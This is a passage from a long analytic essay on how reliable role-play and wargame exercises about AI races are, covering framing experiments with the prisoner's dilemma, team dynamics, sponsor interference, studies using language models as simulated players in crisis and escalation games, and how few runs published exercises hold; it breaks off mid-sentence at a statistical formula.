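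In a comparison published in the *International Journal of Forecasting* in 2002, 933 people played out six conflicts, and 64% of their 158 forecasts matched the real decision. Game theorists who read the same descriptions were right 37% of the time, and people who used their own judgement were right 28% of the time. In 2007 Green and Scott Armstrong reported that experts on conflict did little better than novices when both relied on judgement alone. Across eight conflicts, the experts were right 32% of the time and the novices 29%, compared with 28% for guessing.

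The two later asked people to think hard about each side's point of view without acting it out. Accuracy was only 31% among naval postgraduates and 33% among undergraduates, against 60% for groups who played the roles. So the benefit seems to come from interacting with people who want something different, not just from imagining what they want. Students can apparently represent someone like an angry nurse quite well when another player refuses the nurse's pay demand.

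Green's results are the best evidence that inexperienced players can help predict what real people will decide, and they go against the advice of the counterterrorism experiment. But Green mainly compared students who played with experts who only thought about the conflict, so it's unclear whether experts would have done better still if they had played. The results therefore give an AI policy group some support for choosing a student role-play over a seminar of specialists, but much less guidance on whether the players should be students or officials.

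The choice of conflicts is a weak point. The first study had 158 role-play forecasts but only six conflicts, and a different six might have given a very different average. Green also needed disputes with a known ending and a short list of possible decisions, which excludes many that drag on or end ambiguously. If researchers tend to remember disputes that ended surprisingly, their cases will make experts look worse at forecasting than they usually are.

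That wouldn't explain why the students did so well, but the descriptions of the disputes might. Someone who summarises an old dispute in a page or two knows how it ended and may unintentionally keep the details that led to that outcome. People who write AI scenarios don't know the outcome, so they have to guess which details will matter, and nobody can yet check how accurate the results are.

Most of Green's disputes, such as those over pay, were also smaller and more familiar to students than a race between two superpowers to build superintelligence, which doesn't exist yet and which nobody has negotiated over. Even if AI role-plays were as accurate as Green's, more than one run in three would end in a different decision from the one the real actors made.

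## Experiments on labels, goals and group discussion

The players in Green's studies, like those in AI role-plays, worked from a description someone else had written. Economists and psychologists have tested how much such wording matters by changing the name of a simple game while keeping the payoffs the same. In several experiments, the name alone changed how many people cooperated, apparently because it changed what they expected of one another.

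### One game with two names

Many of these experiments use the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In *Social Framing Effects*, Ellingsen, Mollerstrom and colleagues (2012) paid students in Stockholm the following amounts in Swedish kronor (about 7.5 to the dollar).

| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
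|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | You get 50, the other gets 50 | You get 5, the other gets 80 |
| You defect | You get 80, the other gets 5 | You get 20, the other gets 20 |

A player who cares only about money will defect, because defecting pays 80 instead of 50 if the other player cooperates, and 20 instead of 5 if the other player defects. If both players reason this way, they get 20 each instead of the 50 each they would get by cooperating. An AI race has the same structure if each side prefers to press ahead whatever its rival does, but both would rather accept a shared limit than race. If pressing ahead could also destroy the side that does it, each side may do best to hold back when the other does, which would make an agreement easier to keep.

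In the best-known experiment, published in 2004, Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross had 48 male college students play seven rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. They called it the Wall Street Game for some players and the Community Game for others. Cooperation was 34.6 percentage points higher in the Community Game, according to a table of earlier results in *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (2023). Peers had picked the students as likely cooperators or likely defectors, but these reputations did not predict who would cooperate. The study could easily have missed a moderate effect of character, because if half of the 48 had each reputation, chance alone could explain a difference of up to about 28 points between the halves.

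Liberman and colleagues repeated the experiment with 40 Israeli pilot trainees, using the names Bursa (stock exchange) Game and Kommuna Game, and again found more cooperation under the communal name. The trainees expected this difference, but their flight instructors did not. Other college students asked to predict the results of the first experiment also failed to foresee how much the name would matter. Like the instructors, a facilitator may not expect a title such as "The AI Race" to affect how people play.

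### What a name changes

A game's name could make people more generous, make them keener to look generous, or change what they expect the other player to do. To distinguish between these explanations, Ellingsen and colleagues divided 448 first-year students among four versions of the game, each played once. When both partners chose freely, 26.4% cooperated in the "Stock Market Game" and 44.9% in the "Community Game". In the other two versions, a computer chose for the partner, who knew nothing about the game, and it cooperated as often as real players had. The name then made little difference, with 26.8% cooperating in one game and 28.7% in the other. If the name had simply made people more generous, it should have increased cooperation in these versions too.

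In a second experiment, the partner still had no choice but could see the game and what the student did. The name made no detectable difference, which is evidence against the explanation that it affects choices through a wish to look good. In a third, one player moved first and the other stated a reply to each possible move. The second player therefore didn't have to guess what the first would do, and again the name made no detectable difference.

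The payoff table helps explain how expectations alone could produce the effect. Suppose a player feels bad about exploiting a partner who cooperates, so the 80 kronor feel worth only 35. If the player sees a 40% chance that the partner will cooperate, defecting is worth more on average (26 against 23). At 60%, cooperating is worth more (32 against 29). A name that raises the player's estimate from 40% to 60% therefore changes the decision without making the player more generous.

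The follow-up experiments are weaker evidence than they look. Both used students from the Stockholm School of Economics, where the name had raised cooperation by only about 14 points in the first experiment. With roughly 68 students making each kind of decision under each name, the follow-ups would usually have missed an effect of that size. *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020) offers separate support. Its participants contributed more when the game had the Wall Street name, the reverse of the usual result, but the difference disappeared once the analysis accounted for players' expectations.

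Other attempts to repeat the effect have had mixed results. The 2023 table includes three prisoner's dilemmas that people played once, for money, under either a communal or a financial name. Cooperation under the communal name was 18.5 points higher in the Stockholm experiment and 10.7 points higher in one with 204 players, but 8.9 points lower in one with 52. The average, weighted by the number of players, is about 14 points, well below the 34.6 in the famous study. Results were generally weaker in public goods games, where several people decide how much to pay into a shared pot. In one, using the word "community" did not increase cooperation, apparently because the players had a low opinion of their own community.

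None of these experiments called the game a race or mentioned AI. The closest is a 1974 study, cited in *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects*, in which people cooperated more when told the game represented "international negotiations" than when told it was "economic bargaining". This suggests that an exercise billed as talks between Washington and Beijing would produce more agreements than the same exercise billed as a race. If the label works by changing what players expect of each other, it should matter most when teams commit themselves before learning what their rivals have done, as in Intelligence Rising. An organiser could test this by running the scenario under both titles and asking players, before the first turn, what they expect the other side to do.

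### Goals, options and the last turn

A facilitator who sets victory conditions gives players goals, which is a bigger change than renaming the game. In experiments Morton Deutsch published from 1958, some players read that they were partners and cared about each other's welfare. Others read that their only motive should be to win as much money as possible, and that they had no interest in how the other person did. Players' choices depended on which instructions they had received. Experiments have tested whether stated goals affect cooperation, but they have not measured how large the effect is in a four-hour game about AI.

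Victory conditions can discourage cooperation more than Deutsch's selfish instructions did. A player told to earn as much as possible still prefers the 50 from mutual cooperation to the 20 from mutual defection, and so has a reason to negotiate. If the facilitator instead says that whoever finishes furthest ahead wins, neither player gains from an agreement, because both outcomes leave them level. Intelligence Rising Discourages agreement in a similar way by rewarding a lead over the other teams, although the teams also have a reason to cooperate because they all lose after a disaster. A role brief can encourage agreement, as in Kwa's two games, where one government wanted a pause from the start.

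Announcing the last turn changes how much a player gains by keeping a promise. Suppose two players cooperate every turn, and each will stop cooperating for good if the other cheats. Cheating earns an extra 30 kronor now (80 instead of 50) but costs 30 in every later turn (20 instead of 50), so it pays only if the player expects, on average, less than one more turn. If the game has a fixed chance of continuing after each turn, that chance must be below one half. Once a facilitator says "this is the last turn", a selfish player will cheat because there are no later turns in which to lose money.

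People don't always follow this logic from the start. In *Cooperation through communication*, Kagel (2018) studied prisoner's dilemmas with a fixed number of rounds and let opponents talk freely. In the first round, 95–100% cooperated. Their discussions were mostly about how much more they would earn by cooperating, and they said little about punishment. A known ending therefore needn't stop players from making a treaty, though it gives them a reason to break it near the end. Facilitators could avoid that by rolling a die after each turn to decide whether play continues. No AI exercise series seems to have compared a random ending with an announced one, so we can only guess how much this would help.

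Kagel also found that after an early betrayal, players typically had to compensate the injured side before cooperation resumed. If a game has a fixed menu of options that lets teams sign a treaty, break it or retaliate, but not hand over chips or money in apology, one broken promise may lead to a race for the rest of the game. Free-form actions allow such compensation, but the facilitator then has to judge whether it works. A fixed menu makes runs easier to compare, and an organiser who uses one could reduce the risk of a lasting race by letting players write in one option of their own. This advice is also inference, since Kagel tested conversation between opponents rather than the length of a menu.

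### When several people share a seat

In Intelligence Rising, two or three people usually play each government or company, which could make them more aggressive. In *Beyond the Group Mind*, Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues reviewed 130 comparisons between groups and individuals in situations where each side had reasons both to cooperate and to compete. Groups dealing with other groups were generally more competitive than individuals dealing with individuals.

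The review's explanation is that groups feel more fear and more greed. In the payoff table, fear is worry about ending up with 5, and greed is the wish for 80. A teammate can give reasons for both, by warning that the Chinese team is surely cheating or pointing out how much a secret project would gain. In a related experiment in *Reduction of Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity*, Pinter, Insko and colleagues found that leaders accountable to their group were more competitive than people acting for themselves.

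Pressure from teammates, as well as shared scores, may help explain why players formed a wider range of alliances in the eight-player version of Intelligence Rising than in the later team games. In the team games, a player who wanted a deal with the other side needed teammates to approve it.

Teams are sometimes more cooperative than individuals. In *Using Team Discussions to Understand Behavior in Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, Cooper and Kagel (2023) compared two-person teams with individuals in games that had no fixed end and let players see exactly what their opponents had done. Teams learned to cooperate faster, and their cooperation was more stable. In a check described in a 2022 version of the paper, one member of each pair made every decision while the other stayed silent. Those pairs behaved much like individuals, so Cooper and Kagel attribute most of the effect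 to talking and deciding together.

Discussion may help a team pursue whatever the situation rewards, which would reconcile these findings. Somebody on the team is likely to notice that cooperation is worthwhile when the game will probably continue and cheating is visible, and just as likely to notice that it isn't when the choice is secret and the game is nearly over. AI role-plays often have few turns and many secret actions, which makes them more like the situations in which teams compete. Their players also usually take part only once, so they have little chance to learn.

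When a team is asked for a consensus, the result also depends on what happens if members disagree. Suppose a company has three players, each independently has a 30% chance of favouring a pause, and the company keeps racing unless the team decides otherwise. If all three must agree, the company pauses about 3% of the time. If a majority is enough, it pauses about 22% of the time. If a single supporter can always persuade the others, it pauses about 66% of the time. The example ignores much of what happens in a discussion, but it shows that the way a team decides can greatly change the result even when the players' beliefs stay the same. Organisers should therefore report how teams decided and what the default action was.

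Any extra rivalry from team play may be realistic, because governments and companies also decide in groups and their leaders answer to other people. A game with one person per country may miss pressures that a president would face, so an organiser who wants to predict decisions has some reason to keep the teams, even if they make treaties rarer.

### Sponsors, senior players and facilitators

In a real exercise, people choose the wording rather than varying it at random, and some of them want a particular result. CNA's *Wargame Pathologies* (2019), which grew out of the American research organisation's discussions with the Naval War College, groups wargame failures by the part of the game where they occur. These parts include the objectives, scenario, rules, participants, analysis and audience. Someone with a preferred answer could influence any of them.

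The "witches" in *The Three Witches of War Gaming* (Downes-Martin, 2014) are the game director's own superiors, the senior players who lead teams, and the sponsor. All three tend to be confident and powerful but are seldom expert in game design. Downes-Martin, a professor at the Naval War College, once watched a retired three-star officer redesign a game while leading a team in it, which seriously damaged the results for the four-star sponsor. In another game, a senior leader and the sponsor's representative forced changes halfway through, and nobody could then relate the players' earlier actions to their later ones.

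Downes-Martin also lists three conditions found in nearly all cases of scientific fraud. The people responsible thought they already knew the answer, were under career pressure, and worked in a field where nobody expects to reproduce an experiment exactly. He warns that all three may apply to anyone with a stake in an important wargame. The first and third can apply to AI role-plays, because organisers often hold strong views about AI and never replay a run exactly. Even an honest facilitator who is sure that treaties fail will probably ask harder questions about a proposed treaty than about a proposed sabotage.

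His remedies assume an independent director who can resist the sponsor. When the designers also run the game and write up the results, as in Intelligence Rising, an ignorant general has less room to interfere, but nobody is responsible for objecting if the designers themselves interfere.

However, an exercise without any steering can wander off its subject. Sentient Futures brought animal advocates together to discuss animals, but the game turned into a world war. In War on the Rocks, designers at CNA describe asking the sponsor questions at the start as a normal part of the job. They ask what the organisation wants from wargaming, what objective the players should pursue and what the players should produce. Downes-Martin also wants the sponsor involved early, and distinguishes justified oversight from interference. He recommends asking sponsors what they want, why they want it, why they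 don't have it yet and when they will leave their post, and then writing down objectives that the sponsor can sign. Senior players can suggest changes during the design but should promise to play the game as designed. If someone forces a change during play, the report should name the source of the change and its likely effects.

Facilitators can steer players towards a question without steering them towards an answer. Saying "You must decide this turn whether to allow chip exports" keeps the group on its subject. The moderator in Paris recommended a choice by telling players that the world might survive if they worked together. Those players ignored the hint, but another group might follow it, and an observer couldn't then tell whether that group would have cooperated without it.

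### Labels against beliefs

The Stockholm experiment included students from two schools, so readers can compare the effect of a name with the effect of choosing different players.

| Both partners choose freely | Stock Market Game | Community Game | Effect of the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Södertörn University College | 32.7% cooperate | 53.0% cooperate | +20 points |
| Stockholm School of Economics | 20.7% cooperate | 34.6% cooperate | +14 points |

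Cooperation differed between the two schools by 12 points under one name and 18 under the other, about the same as the effect of changing the name. Both groups were first-year students taking basic microeconomics. Safety researchers and generals differ from each other far more, so there is no reason to assume that a scenario's wording will matter more than the choice of players.

A label can also change how much players' own values affect what they do. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* reports an experiment in Zurich in which 188 people played a public goods game in groups of four, after a test of how much they cared about others' earnings. The game's name hardly affected the average contribution in a single round, but people's values correlated strongly with their contributions when it was called the Community Game (0.64) and weakly when it was called the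 Wall Street Game (0.21). If the word "race" works like "Wall Street", inviting more cautious players to an exercise with "race" in its title may change the outcome less than the organisers expect. In all versions of the game, players' expectations of what others would give predicted their behaviour better than their values did.

Players also bring their own labels. *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects* found that people's spontaneous associations with a game had effects similar to those of a given name. An arms control expert may see a scenario as a treaty negotiation, while a venture capitalist may see it as a contest for a market. Expertise could therefore weaken the effect of an official title, since a diplomat with a detailed view of Beijing has less need of the title as a clue. But if all the players have the same training, they may attach the same meaning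 to a word like "deterrence", and the word would then help them coordinate more than it would help a mixed group.

Higher stakes could make a label less important. The students in Stockholm stood to lose 15 kronor, about two dollars, if they cooperated and their partner defected. At those stakes, the player in the earlier example, who disliked exploiting others, needed to be more than 50% sure that the partner would cooperate. If betrayal cost 135 kronor instead, the same player would need to be over 90% sure, and a label that raised confidence from 40% to 60% would not change that player's choice. Players in a role-play lose nothing real when a treaty fails, so a label may sway them more than it would sway a president, but this is a guess because the experiments used only small sums.

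It is also unclear how several hours of discussion would change a label's effect. When opponents in Kagel's games could talk freely, nearly everyone cooperated at first, so a label could do little to raise cooperation further. The Zurich experiment suggests that a label's effect can instead grow with repeated play. Its players went on to play ten rounds in changing groups, seeing the results after each one. Contributions were similar in the first round, but over all ten they averaged 11.2 of 20 points in the Community Game and 7.4 in the Wall Street Game. Although the experiment had 96 players, it held only two sessions under each name, so this gap rests on far fewer than 96 independent observations.

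## Repeated runs with language models as players

Experiments with groups of people usually include few sessions because the groups are slow and expensive to assemble. A language model can play the same scenario hundreds of times, so researchers can count how often each ending occurs, then change one sentence in a role brief and run the whole set again. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) makes this case for using model players to study international relations. It doesn't claim that models behave like real leaders, and the few direct comparisons with people suggest that they often don't.

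### Why one model's runs differ

When a language model writes, it gives each possible next word a probability, and the software draws one at random. The temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely words. Suppose a model playing a president gives "wait" a probability of 80% and "strike" 20%. At a temperature of 1, it strikes in one run in five. At 0.5, the software in effect squares the two probabilities and rescales them, so the model strikes in about one run in 17 (0.04 ÷ 0.68). At 0, the software always picks the most likely word, so the model never strikes.

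Researchers who use model players therefore partly choose how much their runs will vary. Nobody can do that with a committee of officials.

Even at the default temperature of 1, a language model can give very different advice on the same crisis from one run to the next. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) compared repeated free-form answers from each of five models and found that they differed by far more than changes in vocabulary or sentence structure would explain. GPT-4 was the least consistent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini were the most consistent. Answers varied less when a model had to react to a particular incident than when it had only the opening description of the crisis, perhaps because fewer responses made sense after an incident.

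Running one prompt (the text that describes the scenario and the role) on one model many times averages out only the random draws. Changing the prompt or the model can also change the results. If a model goes to war in 300 of 1,000 runs, its war rate under that prompt is 30%, give or take three points. A reworded prompt might produce war 60% of the time, and another model might never go to war.

*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) reports 3,604 games about a dispute over Greenland, with more than 108,000 recorded actions. According to the paper, the results describe how a given model behaves under a given role prompt, not how any state would behave. Running another 3,000 games would make that description more precise but still wouldn't show how Denmark would behave.

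### The first escalation experiments

Much of the interest in model players goes back to *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), which tested five models from 2023 in three scenarios that began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no attack. Each model played each scenario ten times, for 150 runs in total. In each run, copies of one model controlled eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. Another model did part of a facilitator's job by describing the consequences to everyone. The researchers scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear escalation.

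None of the five models significantly de-escalated over the two simulated weeks in any scenario. GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26 in the scenario without an initial attack. In some runs with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the score rose by more than half in a single turn, and the researchers found these jumps hard to predict. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 occasionally did.

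Even in the scenario without an attack, the nations' descriptions gave them conflicting goals, and one nation wanted to regain its historic territory by any available means, including force. The results therefore don't show that the models escalated for no reason. Companies have long since replaced these models, so their escalation rates are now mainly of historical interest.

One of the paper's suggestions for future work is still useful: stopping a run just before an escalation and replaying it from there many times. If the model attacks in nine replays out of ten, the situation made an attack likely, and if it attacks in one out of ten, the original attack was mostly chance. Replaying is one of the few ways to measure how much a run's ending depended on chance at a particular moment, but organisers can't do it with human players, who would remember the first run.

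### Nuclear weapons in 20 of 21 games

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games across seven scenarios. Every turn, each side picked one of 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, before seeing the other's choice.

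In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets rather than whole cities. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. All-out nuclear war was rarer. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the software's random accidents escalated a less extreme choice, and Gemini chose it once.

Twenty games out of 21 is compatible with a true rate between about 76% and nearly 100%. That range applies only to further games with the same models, scenarios and rules. The rules favoured escalation, since territory went to whichever side had escalated further that turn, and threats to destroy cities counted in full only after either side had used a tactical weapon. In one scenario, both leaders were told that hesitation meant annihilation and that success required "decisive nuclear action". As in Intelligence Rising, the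 design could produce much of the result by itself.

The choice of models mattered too. The only game without nuclear use lasted 40 turns, with GPT-5.2 playing against itself in a scenario about keeping allies' trust. In the same scenario, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities, and their game lasted 16 turns. Payne ran each pairing only once in a given scenario, so chance may explain part of the difference.

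Deadlines seemed to change who won. Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. Claude won all six of its games without a deadline but only two of six with one. There were few games, and the scenarios with deadlines also described different crises with higher stakes, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the story. Running the same crisis with and without a deadline would separate them.

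### Objectives or training text

League and Dawson (2026) expected similar escalation when they ran their own game with model players, but at first they didn't see it. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* describes a game in which a long-standing border dispute between two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, has become a military crisis. In the first version, the players set their own goals and avoided war, though they staged nuclear demonstrations. In the next version, Red had new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. The designers then told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

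League and Dawson suggest that models escalate because of the objectives a game gives them. They contrast this with the view of Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who blame the text models learn from. According to Panda and Reddie, that text contains much more about coercion, deterrence and the logic of nuclear war than about how leaders calm a crisis.

League and Dawson admit that three cases with a few runs each can't settle the matter. Payne's players also chose their moves from a menu, while League and Dawson's wrote their own, so the form of the moves may matter as well as the objective.

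Earlier results suggest that objectives and training text don't fully explain how the models behave. Payne gave different models the same scenarios and they behaved differently, so objectives can't explain everything. The fifth model that Rivera and colleagues tested, GPT-4-Base, was a version of GPT-4 that had not gone through the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. About 7% of its actions were nuclear, while the finished GPT-4 had none, although the two presumably learned from much the same text. The base model also saw a shorter history of the game, which may have contributed to the difference. Even so, the later training may matter as much as objectives and training text.

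Both explanations could be right. An instruction to settle a dispute "on your terms" indicates what sort of leader the model is playing, and the model may then draw on its training text for what such leaders usually do next.

A researcher could test part of this by running four versions of the border crisis, combining the presence or absence of the objective with either a menu or free-form moves. Fifty runs of each would take 200 games per model. If nuclear use rose only in the versions with the objective, whether moves were free-form or from a menu, League and Dawson's explanation would look much stronger. The role of training text is harder to test because it would require models trained on different text but otherwise alike.

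League and Dawson criticise wargames with human players more broadly. They say that most of the games they have reviewed that were presented as analytic don't properly measure statistical significance, account for errors and biases, or include enough control runs. They write that wargamers normally rely on a few runs with many uncontrolled variables because resources are limited, but that other sciences wouldn't accept this. They add that games push players towards action more than reality does. This is also true of most AI role-plays, where a team that spends its turn waiting loses part of its limited playing time.

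### Experts and simulated experts in the same crisis

The best test of whether language models can stand in for wargame players is *Human vs. Machine* (2024), in which people and models played the same game. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues recruited 214 people with backgrounds in the military, government, intelligence or academia and put them in 48 teams. The teams advised the American president on a standoff near Taiwan between a US aircraft carrier group and many small Chinese militia vessels. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played separately. In each simulated game, one model wrote the discussion and decisions of an entire six-person team. There were 80 games for each set-up.

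The researchers randomly varied how accurate a new AI weapon was and how well its crew had trained. Before the second move, every team learned that the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties. Some teams then faced a China that wanted to escalate, and others faced one that wanted to keep the status quo.

| | Human teams | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the weapon | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
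| Training of the crew | No effect | Effect | No effect | No effect |
| China's response | Effect | Effect | Effect | Effect |
| Actions chosen about as often as by human teams, out of 21 | | 16 | 10 | 9 |

The first three rows are less encouraging than they look, because two of the three changes had no detectable effect on people. Kertzer's comparisons of elites and the public have the same weakness. The researchers also counted an action as a match when they found no significant difference, and with only 48 human teams they could have missed fairly large differences. The two more advanced models matched people on fewer actions than GPT-3.5 did, so more capable models don't necessarily behave more like people.

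All three models were more likely than people to tell the fleet to hold fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon choose targets automatically. Another test compared briefings with and without the president's priorities, which were, in order, to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation. With the priorities included, GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often. GPT-4 and GPT-4o became less likely to choose some of the options for holding fire, but didn't fire more. Including the objectives changed the models' choices, as League and Dawson would expect, but it affected each model differently.

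In the simulated discussions, players made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when the prompt told them they had to discuss the problem to reach agreement. Lamparth and colleagues call this a "farcical harmony". Longer discussions also made the models' advice more aggressive. Simulated teams that always agree lack the stubborn player who can change a human team's decision.

The researchers changed the simulated players' professions, ages and genders, but none of the three models made significantly different choices. There was still no significant difference when the researchers described everyone on a team as a strict pacifist, or everyone as an aggressive sociopath. Real teams of pacifists and sociopaths would surely give a president different advice. An organiser who used these models to compare students with generals would have wrongly concluded that the player pool doesn't matter,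 because the models' choices didn't change significantly with the players' backgrounds.

### People and models in an AI race

Newer models have the opposite problem, at least in a simpler game. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) compared seven models with 341 people from an earlier experiment by Domingos and Han. In the game, two companies race to develop AI. Each round, a company either develops safely and moves one step, or develops unsafely, moves one and a half steps and earns more money that round. From the fifth round on, the race has a one in five chance of ending after each round.

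The company in front wins a prize of 100 points, but it may then lose everything it has earned. The chance of losing everything is 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version, if the company has developed unsafely in every round, and half that if it has done so in half the rounds. Only the winner faces this risk, and nobody else is harmed. The game therefore penalizes racing much less than Intelligence Rising does, so the rates of unsafe development in one can't be used to predict those in the other.

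Each model played 30 races, which gives 60 records of play. The researchers sorted the human players' games into four rough patterns, two of them rare, and matched each model's games to the nearest pattern. The table shows the results for five of the models.

| Player | Unsafe choices in first five rounds | Cautious starters | Aggressive starters | Other patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 56% | 39% | 50% | 11% |
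| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 52% | 33% | 15% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 2% | 78% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | 0% | 83% | 17% |

People varied far more than most of the models. At each level of risk, some people almost never chose unsafe development and others almost always did, while each model stayed within a fairly narrow range. Claude Opus 5 chose unsafe development nearly every time when the risk was low and almost never when it was high, so a researcher would learn little more from ten of its races at one risk level than from a single race.

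GPT-5.4-nano made unsafe choices about as often as people did and showed all four patterns, but it seems to have made those choices for different reasons. The best predictor of a person's next choice was what the opponent had just done. This made up 48% of the predictive weight in a statistical model of people's play, but only 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. For Claude Sonnet 5 the figure was 51%, but it chose unsafe development only 22% of the time. Without the human results, researchers could not have known that GPT-5.4-nano was the better substitute for studying how often people race, and Claude Sonnet 5 for studying how they react to a rival.

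Pham and colleagues also gave some of the models one of six personalities, from very cautious to very bold. Moving from the most cautious to the boldest raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Before the races with human players, Domingos and Han measured the players' appetite for risk by having them choose between real gambles. This measure had almost no relation to how often the players later developed unsafely (a correlation of −0.015).

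The models in the Taiwan game ignored their players' characters, while the models in this race exaggerated them. The newer models may follow instructions more closely, but the set-ups also differed, because each model in the race played one executive instead of writing a whole team's discussion. Either way, an organiser who asks a model to play "a cautious safety researcher" and then "a hawkish general" is likely to learn how strongly the model responds to the words "cautious" and "hawkish".

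### Model players as a pilot stage

Designers can learn something about a scenario from model players before spending money on human ones. Pham and colleagues had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, play the same race under eight stories. When the story was about technology, the model never developed unsafely at any level of risk. In other stories, it developed unsafely up to a third of the time. If changing the story has a similar effect on several models, a designer has good reason to test both stories on people.

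The models may also be reacting to details people would never notice, such as which letter stands for a move. When the researchers replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q, the choice of story affected the small model's play only when P stood for "safe". This model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time. A designer should therefore check first that a model can follow the game. The researchers ran this check only on the small model, and larger ones may do better.

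Runs with models can also miss an effect that a wording has on people. If several models play the same way under the titles "The AI Race" and "The AI Talks", people may still respond to the difference, as players did in several of the label experiments. Pilot runs can help identify which wordings to test on people, but they can't rule out that a wording affects how people play.

Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that models will ever replace people in matrix games, in which players invent their own actions and argue about the results. A model has no grudge against the facilitator or liking for another player, and it doesn't forget things as people do. Cohen also points out that designers of professional games usually care more about how players reach a decision than about how the game ends. These are good arguments against using models to stand in for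 officials, because grudges, friendships and lapses of memory are part of why human runs differ. They matter less if a designer only wants to find a confusing instruction, or a move so strong that every player will choose it.

Payne is more hopeful and thinks models could eventually play thousands of games to explore how crises develop, provided researchers first establish where models do and don't reason like people. For AI role-plays, making that comparison would mean giving the same scenario to many human groups and to several models, as Lamparth and colleagues did with a scenario about Taiwan. The human data in the race game come from individuals making a simple choice each round, not from teams negotiating for hours.

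Until somebody collects such data, an organiser shouldn't use the spread of a model's results to decide how many human groups to recruit. People in the same game did almost everything the rules allowed, but an organiser who relied on Claude Opus 5's ten nearly identical races might conclude that one or two groups are enough.

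## How many runs are held and how many would be needed

One or two groups can show whether players understand a scenario, but not how often it ends in a race. Organisers have published between three and ten runs of most AI scenarios, and in the longer series they have usually changed something between runs.

| Series | Runs | Players per run | Hours per run | Same scenario each time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
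| Intelligence Rising, 2020–2024 | 43 | Usually 8–12 | About 4.5 | Same core rules, small changes |
| AI Futures Project | Over 30 | 8–14 | 4 | No, the starting date moved |
| RAND, two economic scenarios | 26 in total | 10–16 (RAND's usual size) | 2 | Two scenarios |
| RAND, Viral Uplift | 10 | About 12 | 2 | Not stated |
| RAND, Two Moonshots | 6 | 10–16 (RAND's usual size) | 2 | Not stated |
| RAND, Robot Insurgency | 4 | 11–14 | 2 | Small changes between runs |
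| RAND Europe, cyber crisis | 3 | 15–20 | Not stated | Yes, in three countries |

These add up to more than 120 runs, but they come from at least eight scenarios with different rules and endings. That many runs of a single game would be enough for a decent experiment.

### Why organisers hold so few

Senior people have little time, and a two-hour exercise with 12 of them uses 24 hours of it. *Red Kraken* describes a session that CSIS, a Washington think tank, led with members of two US House of Representatives committees. A bipartisan group played the American side, while an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and records of more than 150 Chinese cyber operations played Beijing. Using software for the opposing team means the organiser doesn't have to find people to play it. But the committee members can't simply repeat the exercise five more times, because they would remember the scenario.

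Facilitators are scarce too. Intelligence Rising relied on three people for four years, and a RAND run needs a facilitator, an expert to brief the players and a notetaker. Even so, these exercises are small by military standards. Full-scale wargames can last more than a week, take a year to plan and need a staff of adjudicators.

*Rehearsing the Future*, a forum post, describes tabletop exercises as typically expensive and open only to elites. It presents a free, single-player digital exercise about election misinformation. Researchers could collect hundreds of runs of such a game cheaply, but the player has no human rival to bargain with, so the results would be little evidence of whether two governments could reach a treaty.

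AI progress also makes scenarios go out of date. Robot Insurgency is set in late 2025 or early 2026, so a group playing the original text now would be responding to a crisis in the past. At Intelligence Rising's pace of about 11 games a year, an organiser would need about nine years to play one scenario 100 times, and few scenarios about AI would still make sense by then.

### RAND's unpublished runs

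RAND holds runs faster. The 52 runs that Girven counted took about a year. RAND now reports "hundreds" of simulations. If that means at least 200, the 46 runs in its *Infinite Potential* reports are less than a quarter of the total.

The gap may be innocent, since nobody normally publishes the results of a training session. But RAND's standard format includes a notetaker, so much of the laborious work may already be done. Coding the notes from 150 past runs would take analysts some months, while holding 150 new runs would take RAND nearly three years at the pace Girven reported. Until somebody codes the notes, outsiders can't tell whether the published runs are typical.

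### Why 119 players are fewer than they seem

The players in a run produce one ending between them, so the unit of analysis for endings is the run. Researchers can also ask each player privately whether to pause AI development, but people who have spent two hours together have heard the same arguments, perhaps from the same persuasive player, so their answers may be similar. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures this similarity. It is 0 if answers from the same run are no more alike than answers from different runs, and 1 if everyone in a run gives the same answer.

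The ICC determines how much information researchers lose by questioning people in groups. They calculate the loss with the design effect, where m is the number of players per run:

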